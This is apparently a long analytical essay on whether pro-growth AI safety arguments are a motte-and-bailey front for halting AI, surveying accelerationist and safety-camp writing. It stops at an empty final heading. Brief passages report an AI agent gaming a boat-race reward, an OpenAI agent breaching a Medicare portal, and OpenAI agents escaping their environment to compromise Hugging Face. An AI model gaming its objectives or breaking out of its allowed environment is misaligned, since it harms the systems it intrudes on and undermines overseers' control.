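# The motte-and-bailey charge against pro-growth arguments for AI safety

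## What the charge is and what it would take to prove it

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of its campaigners argue that it is also good for technology, because people accept technology they trust and one disaster could set a whole field back for years. Their opponents think this talk of progress is a respectable front for stopping AI, because people in the same movement sign letters asking for a pause in AI development, support legal bans or predict human extinction. Philosophers call this kind of tactic a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger has left.

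### The two camps

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no special regulation. They have commercial reasons and a moral one. According to Prospect, they expect AI to save lives, and so think people alive now owe it to future generations to speed up the research. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute from the news agency AFP, names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on.

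Safety advocates campaign for measures against severe harm from advanced AI, whether or not they favour a pause. The AFP guide calls them "doomers", their opponents' word. Its list includes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. These people want different things. Amodei's company sells some of the most capable AI models in the world, while Yudkowsky thinks that models not far beyond them could kill everyone.

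eNCA puts a "cautious middle" of large firms such as Google and Microsoft between the camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, rejects the picture of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The division into two camps is enough for stating the charge but a poor basis for deciding it, because the charge concerns what particular people say and mean.

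An accelerationist might understandably suspect a trick, because both mild reassurances about regulation and a proposed ban on building data centers go by the name of safety. In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are known for slow bureaucracy. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's essay against pausing AI, describes a bill from the same year by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI development depends. Leicht expects such a ban to crash the AI market, and attributes the momentum behind it to "the zealous wing of AI safety advocacy".

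### Shackel's castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) catalogued the rhetorical tricks of postmodernist writers and named one of them after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. The inhabitants prefer to live in the bailey, so they retreat to the motte only when a serious attack comes and move back out when the attackers give up.

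In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bailey is the position its proponents want but cannot defend well, and the motte is a position they can defend but do not much care about. According to Shackel, the doctrine survives by "systematic vacillation" between the two.

His main example is the French philosopher Michel Foucault on truth. Foucault wrote that "truth is already power", which sounds like a radical discovery, but elsewhere he explained that by "truth" he meant a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition throughout the passage and is left with rather ordinary remarks about social institutions. If Foucault meant truth in the usual sense, Shackel argues that the theory is false. Were truth simply whatever belief a society manufactures, the sun would have gone round the earth in Ptolemy's day. The word "truth" can therefore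 express either the dull, defensible claim or the exciting one that Shackel rejects.

Shackel says that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which seems too strong. Most bodies of thought have a well-supported core and some bolder conjectures, and there is nothing dishonest in that. One advocate may also be able to support a claim that another cannot. The fault lies in how people argue, when they retreat to a modest claim under criticism and later return to the bold one with no new argument. Someone who stays with the modest claim has made a concession, and someone who returns with a better argument for the bold one has done what critics ask for.

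By 2014 bloggers had taken up the idea, and Shackel wrote a clarification for Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. The motte-and-bailey is strictly a doctrine, though people had begun to call it a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. A doctrine is a body of propositions rather than a bad argument, and people can move between its bold and modest parts without changing the meaning of any word, as equivocation would require. But a doctrine of this shape makes fallacies easy to commit. In the crudest, which has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey", the speaker offers reasons for the modest claim as though they supported the bold one.

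The distinction matters for a charge against a movement, because one person may defend the modest claim while another advances the bold one. Shackel says it would be unfair to call this a fallacy, since a fallacy needs a single argument. But people who declare their adherence to the same doctrine can be criticized for it together, and some of them may well advance the bold claim while others protect it by defending the modest one.

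Most people who use the term learned it from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. His November 2014 restatement on Slate Star Codex, *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, reduced it to three moves: make a bold statement, retreat to an obvious one and claim that this was the meaning all along, then return to the bold one when the argument is over. In one of Alexander's examples, which is close to the present subject, believers in a technological "singularity" defend it as merely a time when technology will be too strange to imagine, then use the word for a very specific scenario of exploding machine intelligence.

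Alexander also described the opposite abuse, which he called weak-manning, in which a critic picks a real but unrepresentative opponent, the easiest one to attack, and treats that person's view as everyone's. Each accusation can be answered with the other, so an argument can alternate between them indefinitely. His remedy was to argue about a specific proposition instead of a vague label, because then a change of subject is obvious.

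The term caught on in politics. RealClearInvestigations (2020) described the tactic as a weapon of choice in the age of the hashtag, and quoted Shackel's remark that it "is used by many people with many different doctrines". The rhetoric scholar Randy Harris (2003) had already objected, in *Commentary on Shackel*, a response to an earlier conference paper by Shackel, that critics can use the accusation to avoid a real argument, since it lets them distort a position they have not tried to understand.

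### Fitting the castle to AI

In the AI case, the motte is "safety enables progress" and the bailey is stopping or sharply slowing AI. The full manoeuvre would start with an advocate calling for a halt. A critic objects that a halt would deprive the world of new medicines and economic growth. The advocate replies that all anyone wants is the kind of testing that makes people willing to board an aeroplane. The critic agrees with that kind of testing and drops the objection. The advocate then calls for a halt again, without having answered the objection about medicines and growth.

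The charge fits imperfectly, for a reason the accusers tend to overlook. In Shackel's examples, the bold claim is an exaggerated version of the modest one, but a call to halt AI is not an exaggerated version of "safety enables progress". If anything, the two conflict, and showing that well-tested AI sells better does not support a ban. The modest claim can protect the bold one only if the audience sees both as "AI safety" and extends its approval of testing to a halt.

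The label also fits poorly because a bailey is a position people hold openly when nobody is attacking it, while many accelerationists allege an aim that the speaker never admits to. In October 2025, as Semafor reported, Sacks accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. The AFP guide describes the camp's general accusation in similar terms, with doomers as a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Neither version uses the castle metaphor, so "motte-and-bailey" is only a paraphrase of the accusation. The hidden aim isn't a halt to AI in either version. A company that wants to crush its rivals presumably hopes to go on selling AI, so evidence that Anthropic seeks a commercial advantage would do little to show that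 it secretly wants AI stopped.

Shackel's clarification allows the accusers to set one advocate's pause letter beside another's essay on trust and growth, but they must first show that the two people hold a common doctrine, and a common label is not enough to show that. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* largely assumes a common doctrine, and attributes to its subjects one "basic argument" and a well-funded lobbying movement. That may be fair to Yudkowsky and those who agree with him, but it looks like weak-manning when applied to everyone who wants AI companies to test their products.

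### Three accusations that people run together

When an accelerationist calls the pro-growth argument a front, the complaint could be equivocation, inconsistency or insincerity. Each needs its own kind of proof.

Equivocation is the use of one phrase for two claims. "Safety" can mean testing a model before release, or it can mean not building the model at all. A critic can prove equivocation without knowing the writer's intentions, by finding a passage where the meaning shifts and the conclusion depends on the shift. The method comes from Shackel's treatment of Foucault, and it is to substitute the narrow meaning throughout and see which parts of the argument still hold. For example, an argument might run "safety helps industries grow, so a government that wants growth should put safety first and halt AI". With the narrow meaning, it becomes "pre-release testing helps industries grow, so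 a government that wants growth should put pre-release testing first and halt AI", and the premise no longer supports the halt.

Two claims are inconsistent if they cannot both be true. To show that they are, the critic needs the exact content of each claim, including which AI systems it covers, for how long, and what counts as progress. For example, "every restriction on AI speeds up progress" contradicts "a ten-year halt would slow progress, but it would be worth it". The contradiction disappears if the first claim says "some restrictions" instead of "every restriction". The speaker's motives and reputation don't affect whether the claims are consistent.

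A speaker is insincere if they assert the modest claim without believing it, or if they believe it but hide that they also believe the bold one. Public texts alone will rarely settle whether a speaker is doing either. A critic needs to know what the speaker says in private or to friendly audiences, how they act, and what they give up for the stated belief.

The best testimony that some AI safety advocates hide what they want comes from inside the safety camp. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe report that "too many" of the people with whom they discussed pauses think it would be great if progress stopped towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. These people consider a stop infeasible, so they ask for what is feasible. They believe that asking for more would damage their credibility, so they choose their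 words tactically, without telling outright lies. Such a person may say only true things in public and still mislead the audience about what they want. This is a serious admission, though "too many" is not a count, and being tactical about a pause differs from making a pro-growth argument that one does not believe.

The Semafor reporter who covered Sacks's attack, drawing on many years' experience with corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That informed opinion deserves some weight, but it would not persuade someone who already suspects they are.

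Any one of these accusations can be true while the others are false. A careless campaigner might use "safety" to mean crash tests in one paragraph and a ban in the next. That is equivocation, even though the campaigner openly and sincerely believes in both and the claims may be compatible. An enthusiast might define every term and mean every word, but fail to notice that "every restriction speeds up progress" contradicts something said on the previous page, which is only inconsistency. A lobbyist might argue that audits will win customers' trust, while privately thinking that they will do nothing for growth and hoping that they lead to a ban. The lobbyist is insincere, even if the argument is clear, consistent and free of logical errors.

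None of the three is quite the same as a motte-and-bailey, either, which requires a pattern over time: a bold claim, a retreat under challenge, and a return to the claim with the objection still unanswered. Proving it would take a series of dated statements from one speaker, or from people who demonstrably share a doctrine. Holding a modest claim and a bold one together is not enough. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces a comment by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI. Bensinger says that anyone who thinks people worried about existential risk want humanity never to build AGI has not been paying attention. He grants that there is a real risk of too much caution, but thinks the risk of too little is far larger. One may think him wrong about the sizes of the risks, but he states both halves of his view together and doesn't retreat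 from either.

This report therefore starts with the accusers' own words, because some of them allege a hidden halt and others a commercial scheme. It then covers what "safety enables progress" means, since it could be any of several claims, and how the pause letters and extinction warnings are worded. These points have to be clear before we can check whether the same people say both things, and whether a supporter of growth can consistently want a pause. Sincerity comes after that, since there is little point in asking whether people mean what they say before establishing what they said. The report then applies the tests to Anthropic, the natural company to try them on because it both sells AI and warns about it. The remaining questions are how much proving the charge would settle about AI policy, and how accelerationists would fare under the same tests.

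## What accelerationists say

Accelerationists have accused safety advocates of belonging to a cult, taking money to spread panic, serving the political left and helping large companies crush small ones. The narrower accusation at issue here is that safety advocates hide a wish to stop AI behind talk of safety helping progress. Few of the best-known attacks put it that way. Two essays that Marc Andreessen published in 2023 already contain much of the accelerationist case, and in the earlier one he grants that many of the people he attacks are sincere.

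### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called developing AI a moral obligation and the public fear of it a moral panic. A moral panic, as he uses the term, may start from a legitimate concern but inflates it into hysteria, which makes real problems harder to deal with. He wrote that the people using this panic to demand new laws all present themselves as selfless champions of the public good, and he asked whether they are.

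In his answer, Andreessen borrows an idea from economists who study reform movements. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In the case of AI, the Baptists are people who believe that it threatens human survival. "Strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it," Andreessen writes. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from startups and open-source models.

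Andreessen argues that the "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, usually win, and that the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, end up giving them cover even when the Baptists are right. He cites the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but he says the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger.

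The "bootleggers and Baptists" argument is probably the best in the accelerationist literature, because it does not depend on guessing anyone's motives. A campaigner can believe everything they say about trust and growth and still help to pass a law that only a few giant companies can afford to obey. That is a good reason to read any particular bill closely, but not to think that the campaigner wants AI stopped. There is even less reason to think that the chief executives do, since their companies need people to keep using AI, just as bootleggers needed people to keep drinking.

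Andreessen says that impugning motives is not enough, so he also addresses the argument that AI might kill everyone, which he calls a category error. He argues that AI is code that people own and control, that it wants nothing, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also thinks that people who believe in the risk have no testable hypothesis. Because some of them call for measures as extreme as airstrikes on data centers, he questions their motives too, which he says he would not normally do. He says that those who build AI while warning about it are advertising the importance of their own work, that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that the movement as a whole resembles one of California's many cults.

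These explanations don't fit together very well, since members of a cult generally believe what they say. The other two explanations suggest that some advocates say things they don't believe, but Andreessen's evidence against the professional researchers is that they have salaries. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of Andreessen's links to people whose universities, he says, pay them to attack AI, and found Stanford researchers who had identified many benefits in AI and some causes for concern. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky, who is "about as out-there as you can get", as typical of AI's critics, which seems a fair accusation of weak-manning.

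Andreessen tells readers to "watch their actions, not their words" when people who build AI warn about its dangers, because someone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would presumably not be building it. If that suspicion is right, the warning is insincere and the speaker secretly wants more AI. Under the motte-and-bailey charge, by contrast, the reassurance is insincere and the speaker secretly wants less. A critic may believe each of these about different people but can't sensibly believe both about the same person at the same time, although accelerationists often switch between them without comment.

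### "A form of murder"

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) took a harsher tone in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It opens with "We are being lied to" and continues as a creed, with most statements beginning "We believe". Andreessen endorses accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also claims that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

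There is a respectable argument behind Andreessen's claim that any delay to AI will lead to deaths. If AI will find cures, delaying it delays the cures, and people who could have lived will die in the meantime. Most safety advocates would accept that much. But "any" goes too far, because a serious accident could also delay AI and, by Andreessen's own reasoning, lead to deaths. He makes no allowance for the possibility that a precaution that holds up one product for a month and prevents such an accident might save more people than it kills.

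The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* uses "regulation" where Andreessen wrote "deceleration". The substitution matters because people who make the pro-growth safety argument deny that regulation and deceleration are the same. Andreessen may well think they are, but he would need to argue for it, and supporting testing requirements does not by itself show that an advocate wants less AI.

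The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are "not bad people" but bad ideas. In the passage, as quoted by 404 Media, he writes that society has suffered six decades of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". Trust and safety is internet companies' term for dealing with fraud and abuse on their own platforms. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people to do this work. The article also took his quotation marks as a sign that he did not object to the concepts themselves.

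If that reading is right, Andreessen is accusing a campaign "under varying names" of hiding what it does behind respectable words, which is the closest he comes to making the motte-and-bailey charge. Yet his list includes both "risk management", which every bank practises, and "de-growth", whose supporters openly want rich economies to produce less. To treat the two as one campaign, he must assume that the people behind them share a doctrine.

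### Clark's speech and Sacks's answer

Two years later, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) gave accelerationists a text to respond to when he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but Clark said that when humanity turns on the light, it finds that the creatures are real.

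Clark called himself a "true technology optimist", by which he meant someone who thinks that AGI is possible and may arrive soon. That definition includes people who expect AGI to kill everyone. Clark said that he was also optimistic about making AI work "with us and for us", though success was not certain.

A few sentences later he said that he was "deeply afraid". In his experience, AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and behave strangely when those goals don't quite match what people want. His example was an AI agent that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but it learned to score points by circling through the same target for ever, crashing into walls and setting itself on fire. Clark was also afraid because AI had begun to help design its successors.

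He asked the public to force AI companies to publish more, such as economic data for people worried about their jobs and details of misbehaving systems for people worried about how AI behaves. He did not ask for a pause. The speech is a weak example of a hidden agenda, because it puts the optimism and the fear under adjacent headings, and he said he was giving it because it was time to be clear about what he thought.

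Sacks nevertheless saw in it the "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that he denounced that week. Some of Clark's remarks can support that reading. He told his audience that a public debate about AI could bring far more drastic policies than a debate among elites, and that a crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things". He added that some crisis would surely come and that they should have policy ideas ready, which sounds like a plan to exploit a scare. Disclosure rules would also presumably burden a small startup more than Anthropic. But Clark also urged the audience to spend less time pressing their own theories of catastrophe and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders, which someone trying to spread fear would be unlikely to advise.

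Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. Kwon's involvement shows that the accusation depends little on accelerationism, since he works for one of the companies that safety advocates most want to restrain.

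Sacks calls the network of people who warn about AI the "Doomer Industrial Complex", echoing President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", the alliance of generals and arms manufacturers who had an interest in large military budgets. The comparison works against the idea that these people secretly want to halt AI, because an industry that depends on a threat needs the threat to continue. If governments stopped AI, the grants for work on its risks would presumably end.

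### The backlash of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over fears that its technology could destroy humanity. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Soon Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were openly endorsing "pacing", which means slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve without halting development. Amodei titled his essay on the subject "We Must Pace the Frontier".

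Most of what is known about the reaction comes from Johnston (2026), who watched it on Twitter for several weeks and described it in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* Coxon's announcement had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote. Almost at once, figures on the "tech right" began calling safety advocates doomers and extremists, and tying them to the "woke" left and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has strongly influenced AI safety. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

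Johnston wanted to know whether this was honest scepticism or an organised campaign. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected over 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted each over time. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the left, criticising METR (an organisation that measures what AI models can do), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these attacks had circulated for years, but all of them spiked just after Coxon resigned.

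The accounts that led were largely ones with a stake in the outcome. Johnston names the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which have ties to the AI industry, and Alliance for the Future, which he describes as a dark-money group. He lists the White House; Andreessen's firm, which funds some of this advocacy; and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks helped start. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

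This work is useful, but it can't answer the question in its title. Johnston searched for hostile posts and then studied the accounts that wrote them. He can compare those accounts with one another, but a sample chosen this way won't show how much of the public's hostility to AI safety comes from the industry. The spike is also ambiguous, because everyone who writes about AI had a reason to post that week. A coordinated campaign and a crowd reacting to the same news would look similar on his graphs. Sorting the posts that supported Coxon in the same way would have given him a comparison.

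Johnston also belongs to the movement under attack, since he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He had made a similar argument before. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and asked whether someone was paying them. In the later study, he concedes that many safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he replies that the accusation fits the accusers equally well. That may be so, but critics can be right even if someone is paying them.

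The content of the attacks matters more to the motte-and-bailey charge than who paid for them. The accounts in Johnston's study accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to promote left-wing or "globalist" agendas, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Accusing them of these hidden agendas is different from accusing them of secretly wanting to end AI development, which people acting for OpenAI would be unlikely to want.

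### Hidden agenda, money or mistake

Outside Twitter, the autumn's critics mostly alleged either a commercial motive or an honest mistake. The entrepreneur Messer (2026) alleges a commercial motive in *The death of humanity*: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. These complaints about marketing give readers some reason to discount the warnings, but no reason to suspect a plot against technology.

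More of the critics think the advocates are sincere but wrong, and some think that sincerity is the problem. In Reason, Matthew Petti says AI researchers and doomers share an "almost religious" belief that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. He fears that people who believe this will hand the technology to an unaccountable monopoly and ban everyone else's research, leaving the public unable to understand AI or defend itself against harmful uses. Korman (2026) wrote *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse.

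Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate. He was pleased that President Trump and Lina Khan, an antitrust regulator under President Biden, took much the same position. His main reason is that "AI" is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security rather than one thing, and he thinks lawmakers should look at those uses. He and an advocate of pre-release testing could debate this without either of them mentioning motives.

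The essayist in Palladium objects that nobody apart from Yudkowsky has explained why slower development would be more careful. This is a serious objection to the bold claim. If an advocate responded by describing how safety testing has benefited aviation, then went back to asking for a halt, that would be a motte-and-bailey. Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World dismisses *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, as "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". Calling the forecast delusional is different from accusing anyone of hiding an agenda.

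The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks predictions that AI will exterminate humanity are badly wrong, but he does not think that Scott Alexander, who has made such predictions, is concealing anything. The subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) promises to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom. That could seem to support the motte-and-bailey charge, which depends on people blurring that difference. But the essay opens by attacking the extermination scenario in *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, and Alexander's estimates of between one in five and one in three for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) had called most doomer scenarios "preposterous" and Alexander's integrity "inspiring".

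If anything, Pinker's distinction helps the defence, since it implies that a person can support AI safety without believing in AI doom. To use it, an accuser must find someone who argues for AI safety and then claims to have established the case for doom.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He had already complained that Pinker made or promoted personal attacks on social media, and Pinker had replied that his main contribution was a set of reasoned arguments. Alexander, who popularized the term "motte-and-bailey" online, now thinks that Pinker attacks unfairly in one place and presents himself as moderate in another, which is quite close to a motte-and-bailey accusation in the opposite direction.

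The remaining support for the hidden-agenda version is thin. Andreessen describes a campaign "under varying names". Palladium lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has a pro-innovation name, beside Pause AI and calls both "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists". Leahy and Gabe, who are in the safety camp, report that some people ask for less than they want. In the attacks quoted here, no accuser uses the words "motte and bailey" or combines these pieces into an argument.

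### The charge in numbered form

The version below of the argument in these pieces omits commercial motives. It also takes no position on whether AI is likely to kill everyone, since an advocate could be wrong about that and still be honest about growth. Accelerationists have written a great deal in support of the third premise but very little in support of the fourth, which describes the retreat and return.

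1. Some safety advocates tell lawmakers and the public that safety measures help technological progress and prosperity.
2. The same advocates, or people who demonstrably share a doctrine with them, ask for AI development to be stopped or sharply slowed.
3. Stopping or sharply slowing AI would sacrifice much of that progress, including medical advances that would have saved lives.
4. When critics object to this cost, the advocates defend only the claim that safety helps progress. Later they ask for the halt again, with the objection still unanswered.
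5. The advocates would want the halt even if safety measures did nothing for progress, and they keep this from the audience they are reassuring.

Accelerationists conclude that the pro-growth argument is a front. In their view, advocates use it to win approval for "AI safety" from people who would reject a halt to AI development, then use that approval to pursue a halt.

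## Five things "safety enables progress" can mean

People who say that safety helps progress can mean any of five things: customers buy what they believe is safe, a disaster would turn the public against AI, reliable software is better software, developers with good control over a system can safely move faster, or nobody would benefit from economic growth if humans went extinct. These claims support very different policies. For example, wanting customers' trust gives a company good reason to test its products but little reason to stop making them.

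### Trust

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, made the trust claim at a meeting of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. As TIME reported, she said: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." A hospital, for example, will not buy software that might misread scans. It may buy the software once a credible tester has checked it, and the maker can spend the revenue on a better version. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that companies scare customers away when they rush models to market without adequate review. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices, depends partly on this mechanism.

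But adoption depends on how safe people think a product is, and they may be wrong. According to R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, driverless cars are already far safer than human drivers, yet HumanProgress cites polls in which most Britons consider them unsafe. Distrust also doesn't always prevent adoption. In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice cited a poll in which 66 percent of voters did not trust technology companies to prioritize AI safety on their own. Many of those voters presumably used chatbots anyway.

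The claim is probably most true of hospitals, banks and other buyers who would be held responsible for a failure. But even these buyers give a company as much reason to advertise its safety as to improve it, and advertising is cheaper.

### Backlash

A disaster can frighten the public so much that politicians impose harsh rules, which then outlast the fear, so anyone who wants AI to flourish should want to prevent the first disaster. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and firmly favours progress, made a similar political argument in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress in June 2023. He told fellow optimists that people were already worried and looking for solutions, and that if nobody offered one that let AI development continue, they would adopt another. AI might then go the way of nuclear power, "where nothing gets approved and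 progress stalls for decades".

Nuclear power is the standard example, but it fits the argument imperfectly because accidents seem to have hastened a decline that also had other causes. American utilities were cancelling reactor orders several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. France went on building reactors through the 1980s. Germany closed its remaining reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but an earlier government had already planned to phase them out.

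Crawford himself puts little weight on accidents when explaining the nuclear industry's troubles. Replying to readers of The Roots of Progress, he partly credited containment and other safety engineering for the absence of casualties at Three Mile Island. He blamed the industry's troubles on a review and approval system in which regulators had no incentive to balance costs against benefits. An accelerationist could accept all of this and conclude that the best way to protect AI is to keep its regulators weak. The backlash claim is therefore a good argument for preventing accidents, but it supports a particular regulation only if that regulation prevents them at a reasonable cost.

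The flyingpenguin blog post *No Brakes, No Speed* offers steam boilers as a more encouraging precedent. When manufacturers certified their own boilers, hundreds exploded every year and destroyed public trust. According to the post, steam power grew after a safety code gave factory owners and insurers a reason to trust boilers they had not built. If the post means the American boiler code of 1915, the dates fit poorly, because steam had transformed factories, railways and shipping long before then, evidently despite hundreds of explosions a year.

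An accident has already slowed AI development, though only at one company and far less severely than the comparison with nuclear power would suggest. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by pausing some work on its most capable models.

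### Engineering

Crawford's main argument, which has little to do with politics, is that progress includes health and safety as well as wealth, so a car with seat belts is a better car. The first cars had no seat belts or even turn signals, many X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation, and companies sold drugs without testing them. Engineers and doctors solved these problems by studying what had gone wrong, which was reliable but meant that people had to die first. During the twentieth century, societies increasingly demanded tests before a product went on sale, which Crawford counts as an achievement. He expects AI to need the same care even if it never develops goals of its own, because ordinary bugs could cause disasters in software that runs aeroplanes, power plants or financial markets.

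This version is the hardest to dispute, which makes it the most useful motte. Everyone prefers an AI agent that does not delete the customer's files. But the company that sells the agent already has a strong incentive to prevent this, so the argument gives only modest support to a law. Other safety work doesn't improve the product for its buyer. For example, a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon protects strangers, and buyers may not pay for that.

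Critics of regulation have their own version of the seat belt argument. According to RealClearMarkets' *AI Doomsayers Shouldn't Fear Human Progress* (2023), innovation will create AI's "seatbelt", and regulation will delay it by making companies spend time and money placating officials. The economists Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, similarly warn that companies usually have too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strong AI regulation would weaken that incentive further and reduce experimentation. Both are fair objections to a badly designed rule. But after a seat belt is invented, someone still has to install it, and even the R Street Institute, which is generally wary of regulation, lists seat belts among the safety measures that made driving less dangerous.

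One of Crawford's readers, who took the "don't panic" side, objected to the framing: "I don't know who these people are who want no safety at all." The reader wrote that even the strongest supporters of AI progress do not see safety as the enemy, but object to too much of it, at the wrong time and of the wrong kind. In 2023, the reader argued, language models were not superhuman and controlled almost nothing, and nobody could foresee which safety measures would work, so developers should improve them as the technology advanced. If everyone waits for a guarantee, "we will never proceed". Crawford conceded that he should perhaps have said that many people see *concern* about safety as the enemy. He also agreed that it would be bad to centralize control of AI, overregulate it or pause its development.

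The reader slightly overstates the consensus, since Andreessen's manifesto lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of the enemy. But the main point seems right, because if both camps want products that work, the engineering claim can't settle their disagreement. The reader's argument about timing is less convincing now, because it relied on AI systems controlling almost nothing, and in 2026 AI systems were breaking into other companies' computers.

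Crawford's answer also counts against the charge. He makes the pro-growth safety argument at length but opposes a pause, so he isn't using the argument as a motte for one.

### Brakes

In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science adviser, compared AI regulation to "having brakes on a car". Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023) reports her saying that well-designed regulation "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control". Brakes let a driver travel safely at a normal speed instead of crawling, because the driver can stop for a child in the road. Likewise, a company that can monitor an AI agent and shut it down can presumably trust it with more important work.

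Early motoring also supplies the best counterexample. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every car. These laws kept cars to walking pace, which removed the main advantage of owning one. Drivers can release their brakes when the road is clear, but the flag laws applied even then. An advocate who compares a regulation to brakes therefore needs to show that it would let a careful developer go faster, which the metaphor only assumes.

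Better brakes also make no difference to a driver who was never slowing down for lack of them. AI companies seemed to be in that position for years, but by September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thought that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He was using the link between control and speed to argue for less speed, whereas Prabhakar used it to promise more. These uses are consistent, because saying that good brakes allow a car to go faster implies that a car with bad brakes should slow down, though an accuser might still call the change a bait-and-switch.

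### Survival

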